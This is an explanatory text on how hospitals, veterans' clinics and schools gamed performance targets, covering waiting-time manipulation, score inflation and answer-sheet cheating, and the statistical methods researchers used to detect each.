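Hospitals had several ways to keep an emergency patient's recorded time under four hours. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering the building. Those ambulances could not answer other calls, and Bevan and Hood cite a fatal case. Doctors also reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the week when the government was measuring performance. The extra staff helped the patients who came that week, but the figures gave a misleading picture of the rest of the year.

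A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency admission. Some hospitals put the patient's trolley in a hallway and counted it as a bed. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. Many practices responded by refusing to book appointments any further ahead, so their patients couldn't arrange a visit for the following week.

The National Audit Office found in 2001 that nine trusts had inappropriately altered their waiting lists for planned care, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff made some of the alterations by following an established but incorrect procedure, and others looked deliberate. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a separate watchdog, spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

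The most serious harm in Bevan and Hood's account occurred at a major hospital whose figures were accurate. The hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and this was probably an undercount. An eye patient with a chronic disease may need treatment more urgently at the fourth visit than at the first, but the target covered only the first. This is output distortion, the same problem as in Soviet factories that neglected durability.

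Judging by patient surveys, the official figures probably exaggerated a real improvement in emergency waiting times. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had spent less than four hours there. By 2004–05, the official figure had risen to 96 percent and the survey figure to 77 percent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a gap of 19 points is large. The eight-point rise in the survey figure suggests that waits did get shorter, since hospital managers could not edit patients' answers.

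Nobody systematically audited the figures, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported success was genuine. They estimated that between 7 and 33 percent of organizations in the various inquiries had engaged in gaming. They suspected that the government preferred not to look closely, much as the supervisors of Soviet factories had. The star ratings also left out most aspects of the quality of care. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

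### What bunching at four hours can reveal

Plots of how long patients spent in English emergency departments show a peak just before the four-hour target limit. Such a cluster of cases just inside a cut-off is called *bunching*. It shows that the target had an effect, but staff could have produced the bunching by treating patients faster, moving them to another ward or recording a false time.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) uses the bunching to estimate how the target affected patients. There is no medical reason for an unusual number of visits to end at three hours and 55 minutes, so without a target the distribution of waits should be smooth. The economists fitted a smooth curve to the waits that were too far from four hours for the target to affect, and used it to predict the waits in between if there had been no target. The difference between the prediction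 and the actual pattern is the effect of the target.

A small made-up example shows the calculation:

| Time in department | Predicted without target | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 3:30 to 4:00 | 100 | 180 |
| 4:00 to 4:30 | 80 | 30 |
| 4:30 to 5:00 | 60 | 30 |

About 80 more patients than expected left before the cut-off, and 80 fewer left after it. If 50 of those 80 patients left half an hour earlier than they would have without the target, and 30 left an hour earlier, the target saved 3,300 minutes in total. That is about 41 minutes for each of the 80, or 14 minutes when averaged over all 240 patients.

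Gruber and colleagues used patient records to estimate that the target cut waits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also admitted more of these patients to the hospital, which ends the wait in the emergency department but costs money and uses a bed. The economists applied the same method to deaths and estimated that mortality among affected patients was 14 percent lower than they would have expected from patients whose waits were further from four hours.

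The fall in deaths is strong evidence that the target improved more than the paperwork, since recording a wait of 4:20 as 3:58 would not keep a patient alive. Gruber and colleagues compared patients who were more and less severely ill, and hospitals when they were more and less crowded, and concluded that the shorter waits seem to have mattered more than the extra admissions. Admitting a patient only to meet the target might therefore have been wasteful, even though the target as a whole saved lives.

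A fall of 14 percent is large for a difference of 21 minutes, and the estimate depends on the smooth curve being a good guide to what would have happened without the target. If hospitals moved doctors away from patients who were nowhere near the four-hour limit, the method could miss the harm to those patients. It also cannot detect harm outside the emergency department, such as the delayed eye appointments, which came under a different target.

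Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for that wider damage. They used hospital-level data from the years in which emergency waits fell fastest to test whether hospitals had achieved this by neglecting other work or gaming the figures. They confirmed that waits had fallen dramatically and found no evidence of any of the harmful effects they tested for. Bevan and Hood's cases show that some hospitals did game the target, so the two findings together suggest that gaming was not widespread or harmful enough to show up in hospital-level results. Gruber and colleagues could find the extra admissions because they had individual patients' records and knew where in the distribution to look.

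### New Zealand's six-hour target

In 2009 New Zealand told its public hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95 percent of emergency patients within six hours. The government published each health board's results every three months. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) covers four hospitals from 2007 to 2012 and uses three signs to detect gaming.

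One sign was rounding. Without it, about one in ten patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes should have a stay of exactly 360, but at one hospital the share reached 24 percent in 2011. The second sign was bunching among patients admitted to a ward. The size of the spike is the percentage of these patients who leave in the last quarter-hour that meets the target, minus the average percentage for the quarter-hours just before and after it. For example, if 4 percent leave in the quarter-hour before, 9 percent in the last quarter-hour and 2 percent in the one after, the spike is six points. In 2009 only one of the four hospitals had a visible spike, and it was small. By 2012 three had spikes of around four points and the fourth had one of more than eight.

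The third sign was an unusual number of very short stays. In 2012 one hospital recorded 24 percent of its emergency patients as leaving within 15 minutes. Many had come from a family doctor and gone directly to a short-stay unit, a ward for people who need a few more hours of observation. Sending them there can be good care, but emergency staff never treated these patients, and counting them inflated the number who met the target.

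| Hospital | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Gaming by 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Among the highest |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | Moderate |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | Moderate |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | Among the highest |

Hospital 4 is the one with the very short stays. If they also made up 24 percent of its patients in late 2012, excluding them leaves 73.8 successes among every 76 patients, or 97.1 percent. The hospital would still have met the target, so this practice alone does not explain its rise from 55.5 percent. Hospital 1 only just reached the target, so a few false departure times could have decided its result.

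In interviews, staff at all four hospitals described "clock-stopping", or taking patients off the computer system while they were still in the department. One person at Hospital 2 called the practice unsafe, and one at Hospital 3 objected that staff needed to know who was still there. The hospitals recorded patients' arrival and departure times themselves, with no independent check.

Gaming was more common where a hospital was close to the target, although Tenbensel and colleagues had expected the most gaming at hospitals with the worst waits. This makes sense because a few altered records help a hospital at 93 percent more than one at 60 percent. Hospitals also gamed more once they had somewhere to put patients. At Hospitals 3 and 4, the signs of gaming increased after new short-stay units opened in 2011. Hospital 1 had little money or space, so its staff, under pressure from a new chief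 executive, used ward corridors and a few observation beds.

The researchers attribute the differences mainly to senior managers' strategies rather than to the morals of doctors and nurses. Hospital 3, where managers pushed less hard and some clinicians refused to falsify times, had less gaming but also worse performance. Four hospitals are too few to separate these influences with confidence, and the interviewer had not asked about gaming, so staff may not have mentioned much of it.

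Patients benefited in the first 18 months, probably because hospitals organized patient flow better, but gaming intensified afterwards. Any judgment of the target therefore depends most on whether a study covers only 2009 and 2010, when the target appeared successful, or only 2012, when there was a good deal of manipulation. Once hospitals had made the easier improvements, they found it harder to raise the number further by honest means and had more ways to raise it dishonestly.

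### False waiting times for American veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, set a target of giving patients an appointment within 14 days. Staff measured the wait from the patient's "desired date", which a scheduler entered. In April 2014 a retired VA doctor in Phoenix, Arizona, alleged publicly that the hospital there kept a secret waiting list and that as many as 40 veterans had died while waiting.

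The department's inspector general published an interim report the following month. Investigators sampled 226 veterans who had sought a first primary care appointment in Phoenix. According to the hospital, these veterans had waited 24 days on average, and 43 percent had waited more than 14 days. The investigators found that the average was actually 115 days and that about 84 percent had waited more than 14 days. They also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official electronic list, so their recorded waits had not begun.

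One method the report described was to record the first available date as the date the patient wanted. Suppose a veteran calls on May 1 and asks to see a doctor soon, and the first free appointment is on August 15. The scheduler offers that date, the veteran accepts it, and the scheduler leaves the booking screen and returns to enter August 15 as the desired date. The real wait is 106 days and the recorded wait is zero. Because the appointment is genuine, a check of the hospital's calendar would not expose the trick.

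Managers in Phoenix had cited the understated waits in their performance appraisals, which helped determine awards and pay rises. The problem predated the Phoenix case and extended beyond the city. The inspector general had issued 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005, and in 2010 a senior VA official had sent managers a memo listing the tricks that schedulers used. In the department's national audit, in June 2014, 13 percent of the schedulers interviewed said that someone had told them to enter a different date from the one the veteran had asked for. The head of the department, Eric Shinseki, had resigned on May 30.

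The inspector general's final report, in August 2014, was more cautious about the deaths than much of the news coverage. Reviewers examined the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. They found poor care unrelated to scheduling in another 17 cases, 14 of which involved patients who had died. The inspector general could not conclusively assert that a lack of timely care had caused these deaths. Causation is hard to prove conclusively when patients are already ill, so the report left open whether delays had contributed.

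English hospitals under the star ratings could shorten many waits by reorganizing their work, and many did. The VA's audit, however, concluded that its 14-day goal had been unattainable because demand was growing and there were too few appointments. Schedulers could easily change a date, even though they had no way to add doctors. The department then removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance plans.

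### England's waiting list in 2025 and 2026

England no longer has star ratings, but its government has again made waiting times one of its main promises. The chief target is for 92 percent of patients waiting for planned hospital care to have waited no more than 18 weeks. The NHS has not met it for about a decade, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 pledged to restore it by 2029, with an interim target of 65 percent by March 2026. Emergency departments saw 74.2 percent of patients within four hours in November 2025, against a target of 78 percent for the following March, according to NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2025). The official figure in 2004–05 was 96 percent.

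The recent argument about gaming concerns the waiting list for planned care, which counts pathways rather than people. A pathway runs from a referral to the start of treatment, or to a decision that the patient does not need it, and one patient can be on several. In *validation*, staff check whether each record still belongs on the list. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, describe three types of check. Technical checks find duplicates and errors, administrative checks may cover whether the patient still wants treatment, and clinical checks cover whether the patient's symptoms have gone or call for a different service.

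Removing a duplicate, or the record of someone who has already had the operation, makes a waiting list more accurate, so it is not gaming even when it helps a hospital meet a target. Removing a patient who still needs care and would have come to the appointment makes the list less accurate and defeats the purpose of the target, but both kinds of removal look the same in the monthly totals.

The government began to pay for this work in 2025. A news report from that April, reposted by Patient Safety Learning, said that hospitals would get a payment for each patient they removed, with no limit on the total. In parliamentary answers later compiled by the opposition's health spokesman, Stuart Andrew (2026), ministers confirmed a rate of £33 for each additional "clock stop", or end to a recorded wait, above an agreed baseline. During a validation drive from April to June 2025, about 250,000 more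 pathways came off the list than in the same weeks of the year before.

The NHS paid out £32.5 million for validation in the year to March 2026. At £33 each, that would cover about 986,000 clock stops, but the health department told Parliament that it holds no central figure for the number of pathways removed through validation. It had also not estimated whether the payments were good value. The rate is the same for correct and mistaken removals, so preventing mistakes depends on other rules. Official guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital returns a patient to the referring doctor, and requires a letter to the patient. Ministers supplied no figures on how often hospitals follow these rules.

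#### Pathways that leave without explanation

Analysts have tried to estimate the effect of validation from "unreported removals", which they calculate from the other figures. If a list starts the month with 7,000 pathways, gains 1,800 and reports 1,550 as completed, it should end with 7,250. If it ends with 6,990, there were 260 unreported removals. *NHS*, a health minister's written answer to Parliament (Smyth, 2026), gives these totals for 2025–26: 21.8 million pathways left the list, of which hospitals reported 18.6 million as completed, a record, and the other 3.18 million were unreported removals.

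Unreported removals are a poor measure of validation and an even poorer measure of gaming. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) explains that many are patients whose treatment a hospital recorded too late for the monthly deadline. Others are patients who missed a first appointment, which cancels the referral. Validation can also lead a hospital to report a pathway as completed, and that removal is then not counted as unreported. In June 2026 a minister blurred the distinction by telling Parliament that validation accounted for roughly 15 percent of removals, which is the share of all unreported removals.

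Completed pathways also include patients who were not treated, such as those who died, declined treatment or went back to their family doctor. In a set of records from 2025 that gave a reason, patients had started treatment in 49 percent of the unreported removals and 50 percent of the completed pathways. This suggests that the two groups are alike, but only 113,000 unreported removals, a few percent of the total, had a usable reason, and hospitals that record reasons carefully may not be typical. By linking records, NHS England also found that at least 73 percent of unreported removals involved some hospital care, compared with at least 87 percent of completed pathways. However, a patient who had seen a specialist once may still have needed treatment.

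#### How much of the fall came from removals

Watson and Fisher, writing for the Nuffield Trust, a health research organization, concluded that the care hospitals reported did not fully explain why the list was shrinking. In May 2025 hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals, so the list should have grown. Their arithmetic is correct, but it would have given a similar result long before anyone paid for validation. Unreported removals averaged 17 percent of all removals before the pandemic and have averaged 14 percent since 2021. Without them the list would grow by roughly 3 million a year, and much of that growth would be people who had already had their care.

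Checking whether removals have increased is therefore more useful. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* compares the 4.6 million unreported removals in Labour's first 18 months with the 4.3 million in the previous 18 months. If removals had not risen, the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000. On these figures, the extra removals account for two-thirds of the fall. Sky's headline figure is only 17 percent because Sky measures the extra removals as a share of the whole change from a growing list to a shrinking one, and attributes the other 83 percent to more care. Both figures can be right, so politicians on either side can cite the one that supports their case.

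The government also credits care with most of the improvement. Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* reports the government's statement that hospitals were completing 55,000 more pathways a month than a year earlier, while removals through validation had risen by only 13,500. The department says it does not hold a count of validation removals, so the second figure is presumably the rise in unreported removals.

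The pattern around the interim deadline looks more suspicious. In November 2025, 61.8 percent of patients had been waiting less than 18 weeks, no more than in October. In early 2026, after that figure was published, the NHS told trusts to begin a "sprint" to reach 65 percent by March, and the NHS met that target. *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’*, from HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, quotes experts who attributed most of March's improvement to a record number of unreported removals. The Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026) reports that progress stalled in April and the list grew again.

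Removing patients who have waited more than 18 weeks can raise the percentage considerably. On a list of 7.25 million with 61.8 percent under 18 weeks, removing about 357,000 people who had waited longer would raise the figure to 65 percent without any extra operations. That is more than the usual number of unreported removals in a month, and in practice some of the people removed would be recent referrals, which would lower the percentage. But honest validation would also tend to remove long waits, because a record that someone forgot to close keeps getting older.

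A burst of activity before a deadline and a slump after it is the familiar threshold effect, but it does not show whether the removals were wrong. Hospitals could have saved up legitimate checks for March, and the NHS had planned to spend tens of millions of pounds on extra treatment during the sprint, according to another report that Patient Safety Learning reposted. Removals also do not rise in every good month. Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, by a specialist in waiting-list analysis, found that they were not particularly high in November or December 2025, and found no clear sign that validation had caused November's fall in the list.

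Hospitals have reportedly removed people from waiting lists for not answering text messages, and some of those people may still have needed treatment. Showing that validation had become gaming would require evidence that hospitals removed many such patients, and preferably that they did so more often when it helped them reach a target or earn a payment. The published figures cannot settle this. The Office for Statistics Regulation, an independent watchdog, told Andrew that they do not clearly separate patients who were treated from those removed without treatment, or show how many removed patients later went back on a list. Its March 2026 review, *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026), had found that the statistics still met its code of practice, but asked for a clearer account of unreported removals. NHS England began publishing the number of these removals and planned a detailed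 study of the reasons for them in the summer and autumn of 2026.

By October 2026 the share of patients waiting less than 18 weeks was still only about 65 percent. *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026) reports a forecast by the Health Foundation, a research charity, that on recent trends 92 percent of patients in 2029 will get treatment within 35 weeks, about twice the promised time. In November NHS England publicized further progress. Lister (2026) called it very small in *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand*, a critical article on a campaign site. Referrals are at 21.7 million a year and rising, so even an accurate list will keep growing unless hospitals can treat more people.

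## Teaching to the test and altering test scores

A school test covers only a small part of what pupils are supposed to learn, so teachers can raise scores by concentrating on that part, as the contractors in Texarkana did when they taught the answers to questions on the final test. In the 1990s many American schools gained a reason to do the same. The number of states that rewarded or penalized schools for their test results rose from five in 1994 to 36 in 2000, according to Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* (2016). The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 then required every state to test its pupils each year, publish each school's results and penalize schools whose scores stayed low.

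### Why scores can rise faster than learning

In *Measuring Up* (2008), the testing expert Daniel Koretz imagines choosing among job applicants by the size of their vocabulary. The test has to be short, and it has to use words that only some applicants know, because words that everyone or no one knows would not separate them. In Koretz's example, as reported in *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* by the education blogger Eduwonkette (2008), about 40 words on the test represent a vocabulary of about 11,000.

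Suppose a test uses a list of 40 words to estimate how many of 11,000 words a pupil knows. A pupil who knows 5,500 of them gets 20 of the 40 right, so the score of 50 percent is accurate. If a teacher then gets hold of the list and drills the class on it, the pupil's score rises to 100 percent, but the pupil's vocabulary grows only to 5,520 words, or 50.2 percent of the total.

The teacher doesn't need to see the list in advance if past tests show that the questions always come from the same 400 words, because the class can learn those. A pupil who already knew half of them will again score 100 percent and know 5,700 words, just under 52 percent of the total. The difference between the rise in the score and the rise in learning is *score inflation*.

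Koretz compares a test to a political poll in a 2008 exchange published by Education Week. A poll of 1,000 people can predict an election well, but not if a campaign finds out who they are and spends all its time on them. Koretz adds that even a test with excellent questions that all match the curriculum has this weakness, because it leaves out most of the curriculum and teachers under pressure have a reason to neglect whatever it omits. He made the same argument in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005), against officials who hoped that matching tests to the curriculum would solve the problem.

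### From more teaching to changed answers

Officials hope that schools will raise test scores through more and better teaching. Some Texas high schools at risk of a bad rating did respond this way. They added staff, particularly in remedial classes, and got their pupils to take more math.

Schools can also take time from subjects that the state doesn't test. Teachers in Texas reported spending especially large amounts of class time on test preparation, and because the school day is fixed, other subjects had to lose time. The math scores may be accurate even though students learn less history or music, which nobody measures. This is output distortion if the state still wanted those subjects taught as before, but not if it wanted more math at their expense.

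Schools also coach pupils on the form of the questions. Texas released its test questions each year, and the next year's test used similar types of questions, wording and graphics. Some schools hired outside contractors to help them prepare. A little practice with the format lets pupils show what they know, but further practice mostly teaches skills that are useful only on that test.

Chicago's test had no penalty for guessing. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, noticed that in many classes almost every pupil's answers ended with a long string of the same letter, apparently because teachers had filled in the blanks or told pupils to do it. With four choices per question, filling eight blanks earns two extra points on average. Jacob and Levitt did not count this as cheating, because a teacher could defend it as sensible test-taking advice.

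Schools can also choose who takes the test. If 20 pupils would score 70 and five would score 40, the class average is 64. Excluding the five raises it to 70 without altering any scores or teaching anyone anything. Schools in Texas and elsewhere have held weak pupils back a grade, moved them into special education or encouraged them to drop out. Jacob and Levitt cite research by David Figlio which found that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during official testing periods.

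Finally, teachers can give pupils the answers during the test or change the answer sheets afterwards.

### Comparing two tests

Researchers can detect score inflation by giving similar pupils a second test that nobody has a reason to coach them for. The usual choice in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils. Outside staff run the sessions. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the whole test can cover much more of the subject. Schools get no individual results and face no penalties. But NAEP covers only three grades, and not every year (Koretz and Béguin, *Self-monitoring assessments*, 2010).

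The best-known comparison comes from Texas, where rising scores on the state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), had become known as the "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared fourth graders in one year with fourth graders four years later. They measured gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread, to compare two tests with different scales.

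Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders in Texas gained 0.13 standard deviations in reading on NAEP, a national test, and Black and Hispanic pupils gained 0.15. On TAAS, the state's own test, the gains ranged from 0.31 for white pupils to 0.49 for the group that gained most. A gain of 0.15 would move a pupil from the middle of the earlier class to about the 56th percentile, and a gain of 0.49 to about the 69th. Pupils across the country made roughly the same reading gains on NAEP, so Texas's gains on that test were not unusual.

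In fourth-grade math, by contrast, Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, clearly more than pupils nationally. TAAS scores rose even more, exaggerating a gain that was real and substantial.

Texas officials also credited their program with narrowing the gap between white and minority pupils. By 1998 the gap between Black and white pupils was about half as large on TAAS as on NAEP. Over four years it had shrunk considerably on TAAS but grown slightly on NAEP. If the NAEP results were accurate, the narrowing that officials claimed had not happened.

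Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took TAAS. Schools that do well on one test normally do well on others, and school averages on these three tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. But the correlation between school averages on TAAS math and on the other math test was only 0.02, while for individual pupils' scores it was 0.46. This is what one would expect if some schools coached much more than others, because coaching can lift a whole school's TAAS scores while leaving the order of pupils within it much the same. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions because the schools all came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample.

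The statewide difference may also have causes other than coaching. The two tests may cover different skills. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis which found that TAAS became progressively easier from 1995 to 1998, which would raise scores without any change in the classroom. On the other hand, some pupils were already getting nearly every TAAS question right, so their scores had little room to rise. Lack of effort on NAEP is a weaker explanation, since pupils probably tried no harder in 1994 than in 1998.

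The study appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas, George W. Bush, was a candidate. An earlier report from the same research institute, RAND, had compared Texas's NAEP results with those of other states, allowing for pupils' backgrounds, and found that Texas did well. The new study examined whether the state's own test exaggerated its progress, so the two are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* covers the dispute.

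#### State tests since 2009

State tests still show more progress than NAEP does. The newest estimate, in *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), uses 750 two-year changes in state scores between 2009 and 2024. On average, state scores improved by 0.05 standard deviations more per two years than NAEP scores. Ho earlier found a difference of 0.08 across 26 states in 2003–05. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found the same for four states in the 1990s. The estimates use different methods, so the lower figure may not mean that score inflation has slowed. For comparison, the difference for white fourth graders' reading in Texas works out at 0.09 per two years.

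States that reported larger gains still usually had larger gains on NAEP. After allowing for measurement error, reardon and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between changes on the two tests. NAEP tests relatively few pupils, so its two-year changes are imprecise. A state's results, corrected for the average exaggeration, can sometimes give a better estimate of the true NAEP change than NAEP's published figure. Part of the remaining 0.05 may reflect real progress on topics that only the state tests cover.

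#### A dispute about the cause

In the 1980s, the physician John J. Cannell found that every state using nationally standardized tests reported scores above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Publishers had calculated the national average from pupils tested some years earlier, so real improvement could explain part of the effect, but Cannell blamed cheating by educators.

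In *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, Phelps (2017) argues that Cannell was right and that high stakes and coaching have been wrongly blamed for inflated scores that cheating and lax security caused. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps complains that the evidence against high stakes is thin and relies heavily on a study that outsiders cannot check, because it names neither the school district nor the tests. The objection has some force. Coaching and cheating can both raise state scores without raising NAEP scores, so comparing the two sets of scores cannot distinguish them. Researchers also need to know how common cheating is.

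### Pupils near the pass mark

Many states, and later the federal government, judged schools by the share of pupils who passed. Suppose the pass mark is 60. A pupil who improves from 57 to 61 raises the school's pass rate, but one who improves from 20 to 50 or from 75 to 95 does not. A teacher with a few spare hours can help the school most by spending them on a pupil just below the pass mark.

One teacher, whom Neal and Schanzenbach quote from press coverage, recalled, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teachers also had to cross off the pupils who would pass if they took the test the next day, and concentrate on the rest.

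In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) used Chicago test scores to examine whether teachers judged by pass rates focus on pupils near the pass mark. They studied fifth graders after No Child Left Behind took effect, and pupils who had gone through a similar local reform in 1996. Scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle. The weakest pupils did no better in math or reading than before, and there was only mixed evidence of gains among the strongest. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that the choice of pass mark determines which pupils get their teachers' time.

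The No Child Left Behind Act gave schools little reason to help the children who were furthest behind. This problem differs from score inflation because the pupils in the middle may have learned a great deal. It resembles the threshold effect in hospitals, except that the children on the wrong side of the line stay there for the whole year.

### How to find altered answer sheets

Chicago's elementary pupils took the multiple-choice Iowa Test of Basic Skills in reading and math each May. School staff then "cleaned" the answer sheets, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, before sending them to the district's central office, which gave staff an opportunity to change answers. Jacob and Levitt had pupils' answers to every question from 1993 to 2000, but not the sheets themselves, so they could not look for erasures. They searched instead for classes that had both unusual changes in scores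 from year to year and suspicious patterns of answers, such as the same string of answers from many pupils.

They looked first for a big jump in scores that disappeared the following year. If a teacher changes the answers, pupils haven't learned anything that will help them on the next test. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class from 0 to 1 by its average gain this year, and did the same with the gain those pupils made the next year. They then calculated:

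score indicator = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

Squaring gives more weight to extreme results. These invented classes show how it works:

| Class | Rank this year | Rank next year | Score indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Excellent teacher | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| Possible cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.81 |

In one real class that they suspected, pupils advanced by an average of 1.7 grade levels in a year and then went backwards.

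They looked next for strange patterns of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of correct answers on many sheets. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes on four signs of this, and again squared the ranks and added them up:

- A group of pupils gave an identical run of answers that was very unlikely given their other scores and their backgrounds. If 15 weak pupils all get the last five questions right, that is suspicious, because those are usually the hardest. If ten bright pupils all get the first five right, it is not.
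- Pupils' answers were unusually similar across the whole test.
- The similarity was much stronger on some questions than on others.
- Pupils missed easy questions and got hard ones right, compared with pupils elsewhere who had the same total score.

Either indicator can be high by chance, and students whose teacher spent months on fractions may give some similar answers without any cheating, so Jacob and Levitt looked at how the two indicators varied together. Among the three-quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, the share with an extreme score jump rose only slightly as the answers became more suspicious. Among the most suspicious classes, it rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt extrapolated the slow rise to these classes to estimate how many extreme jumps there would have been without cheating, and treated the excess as cheating. If the estimate is 60 extreme jumps among the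 1,000 most suspicious classes and there are 200, the method attributes 140 to cheating without identifying which ones.

They estimated that staff cheated on at least one section of the test in 4 to 5 percent of classes each year. The estimate ranged from 3.4 to 5.6 percent, depending on the cutoff they used for a suspicious result.

The estimate assumes that the gentle slope would have continued in honest classes, which nobody can observe. Jacob and Levitt therefore tested the method on simulated data, where they knew which classes had cheating. When they assigned pupils to imaginary classes at random, the method found no cheating. When they altered six answers for half a class, it detected fewer than 60 percent of cases, and when they altered three answers for a quarter of a class, it detected 4 percent. When they simulated an excellent teacher who raised scores by as much as the six-answer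 cheat, it wrongly flagged the class 2 percent of the time. The true rate of cheating was therefore probably higher than the estimate.

These numbers also help answer Phelps's objection. If staff in 5 percent of classes cheated and raised their pupils' scores by a full standard deviation, a large gain, the average for all classes would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. The smallest difference between TAAS and NAEP in Texas fourth-grade reading was 0.18. Cheating on the scale found in Chicago could not explain that, although a large amount of undetected cheating might. Coaching, easier questions or differences between the tests probably account for most of the Texas result.

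### The retest

In spring 2002 the Chicago school district let Jacob and Levitt check their method. They used that year's results to choose more than 100 classes, which took another version of the test a few weeks later under conditions that prevented staff from cheating. The table shows the average gain since the previous spring, in points on the test's scale.

| Classes | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Math, first test | Math, retest |
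|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |

The classes most likely to have cheated lost more than half their reading gain and about a third of their math gain, leaving them close to the city average. Classes with large gains but normal answers kept almost all of their gains. So did randomly chosen classes, whose gain fell from 14.5 to 12.2.

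Unusually high scores often fall a little on a second try, and pupils may put little effort into a retest. But both problems would also have affected the classes with large gains and normal answers, so the comparison with the suspected classes is about as convincing as this kind of evidence gets. The district used the results to begin disciplinary action against some staff.

The classes in the second row had looked ordinary on the first test, but the retest showed that their pupils had made only about half a normal year's progress. Their teachers seem to have cheated to hide bad results rather than to produce outstanding ones, so anyone looking only for unusually large gains would have missed them.

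#### When teachers cheated more

In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national average in reading, and to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. Cheating then increased in low-scoring classes but not in average or strong ones. For a class well below average, probation raised the chance of cheating on a given test section by about 0.4 percentage points and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 percent. Averaged over all classes, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The district did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during this period, so the threat of closure alone seems to have led to more cheating.

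Cheating also depended on how difficult it was. It was 65 percent less likely in classes that combined two grades, where the teacher had to deal with two different tests, and about 50 percent more likely where teachers tested their own pupils. In an earlier version of the study, Jacob and Levitt found that teachers cheated most for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, just below the standard that counted for probation, and less for pupils with little chance of reaching it.

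### Atlanta

Atlanta's schools won national praise in the 2000s for rising scores on Georgia's annual test. In December 2008 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported statistically improbable gains at one school, and the next year it found suspicious score changes at a dozen. The state then had the testing company count erasures on every elementary and middle school answer sheet from 2009. The governor appointed special investigators, who conducted more than 2,100 interviews.

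The company's scanners counted answers changed from wrong to right. The analysis flagged a class if its average number of these changes was more than three standard deviations above the state average for that grade and subject. It flagged more than a fifth of classes in 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia.

The Governor's Special Investigators' *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (2011) puts the odds that a class's erasures would exceed the threshold of three standard deviations by chance at one in 370, and the odds of reaching five at about one in 1.8 million. These figures are too precise because they assume that honest erasures follow a bell curve, and a teacher who tells the whole class to check its work could produce a cluster of corrections. The contrast with the rest of the state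 is better evidence of cheating than these odds, and the confessions are stronger evidence than either.

Investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, of whom 82 confessed. The 178 include principals whom investigators held responsible because they should have known about the cheating, though the figure is sometimes quoted as the number of people who changed answers.

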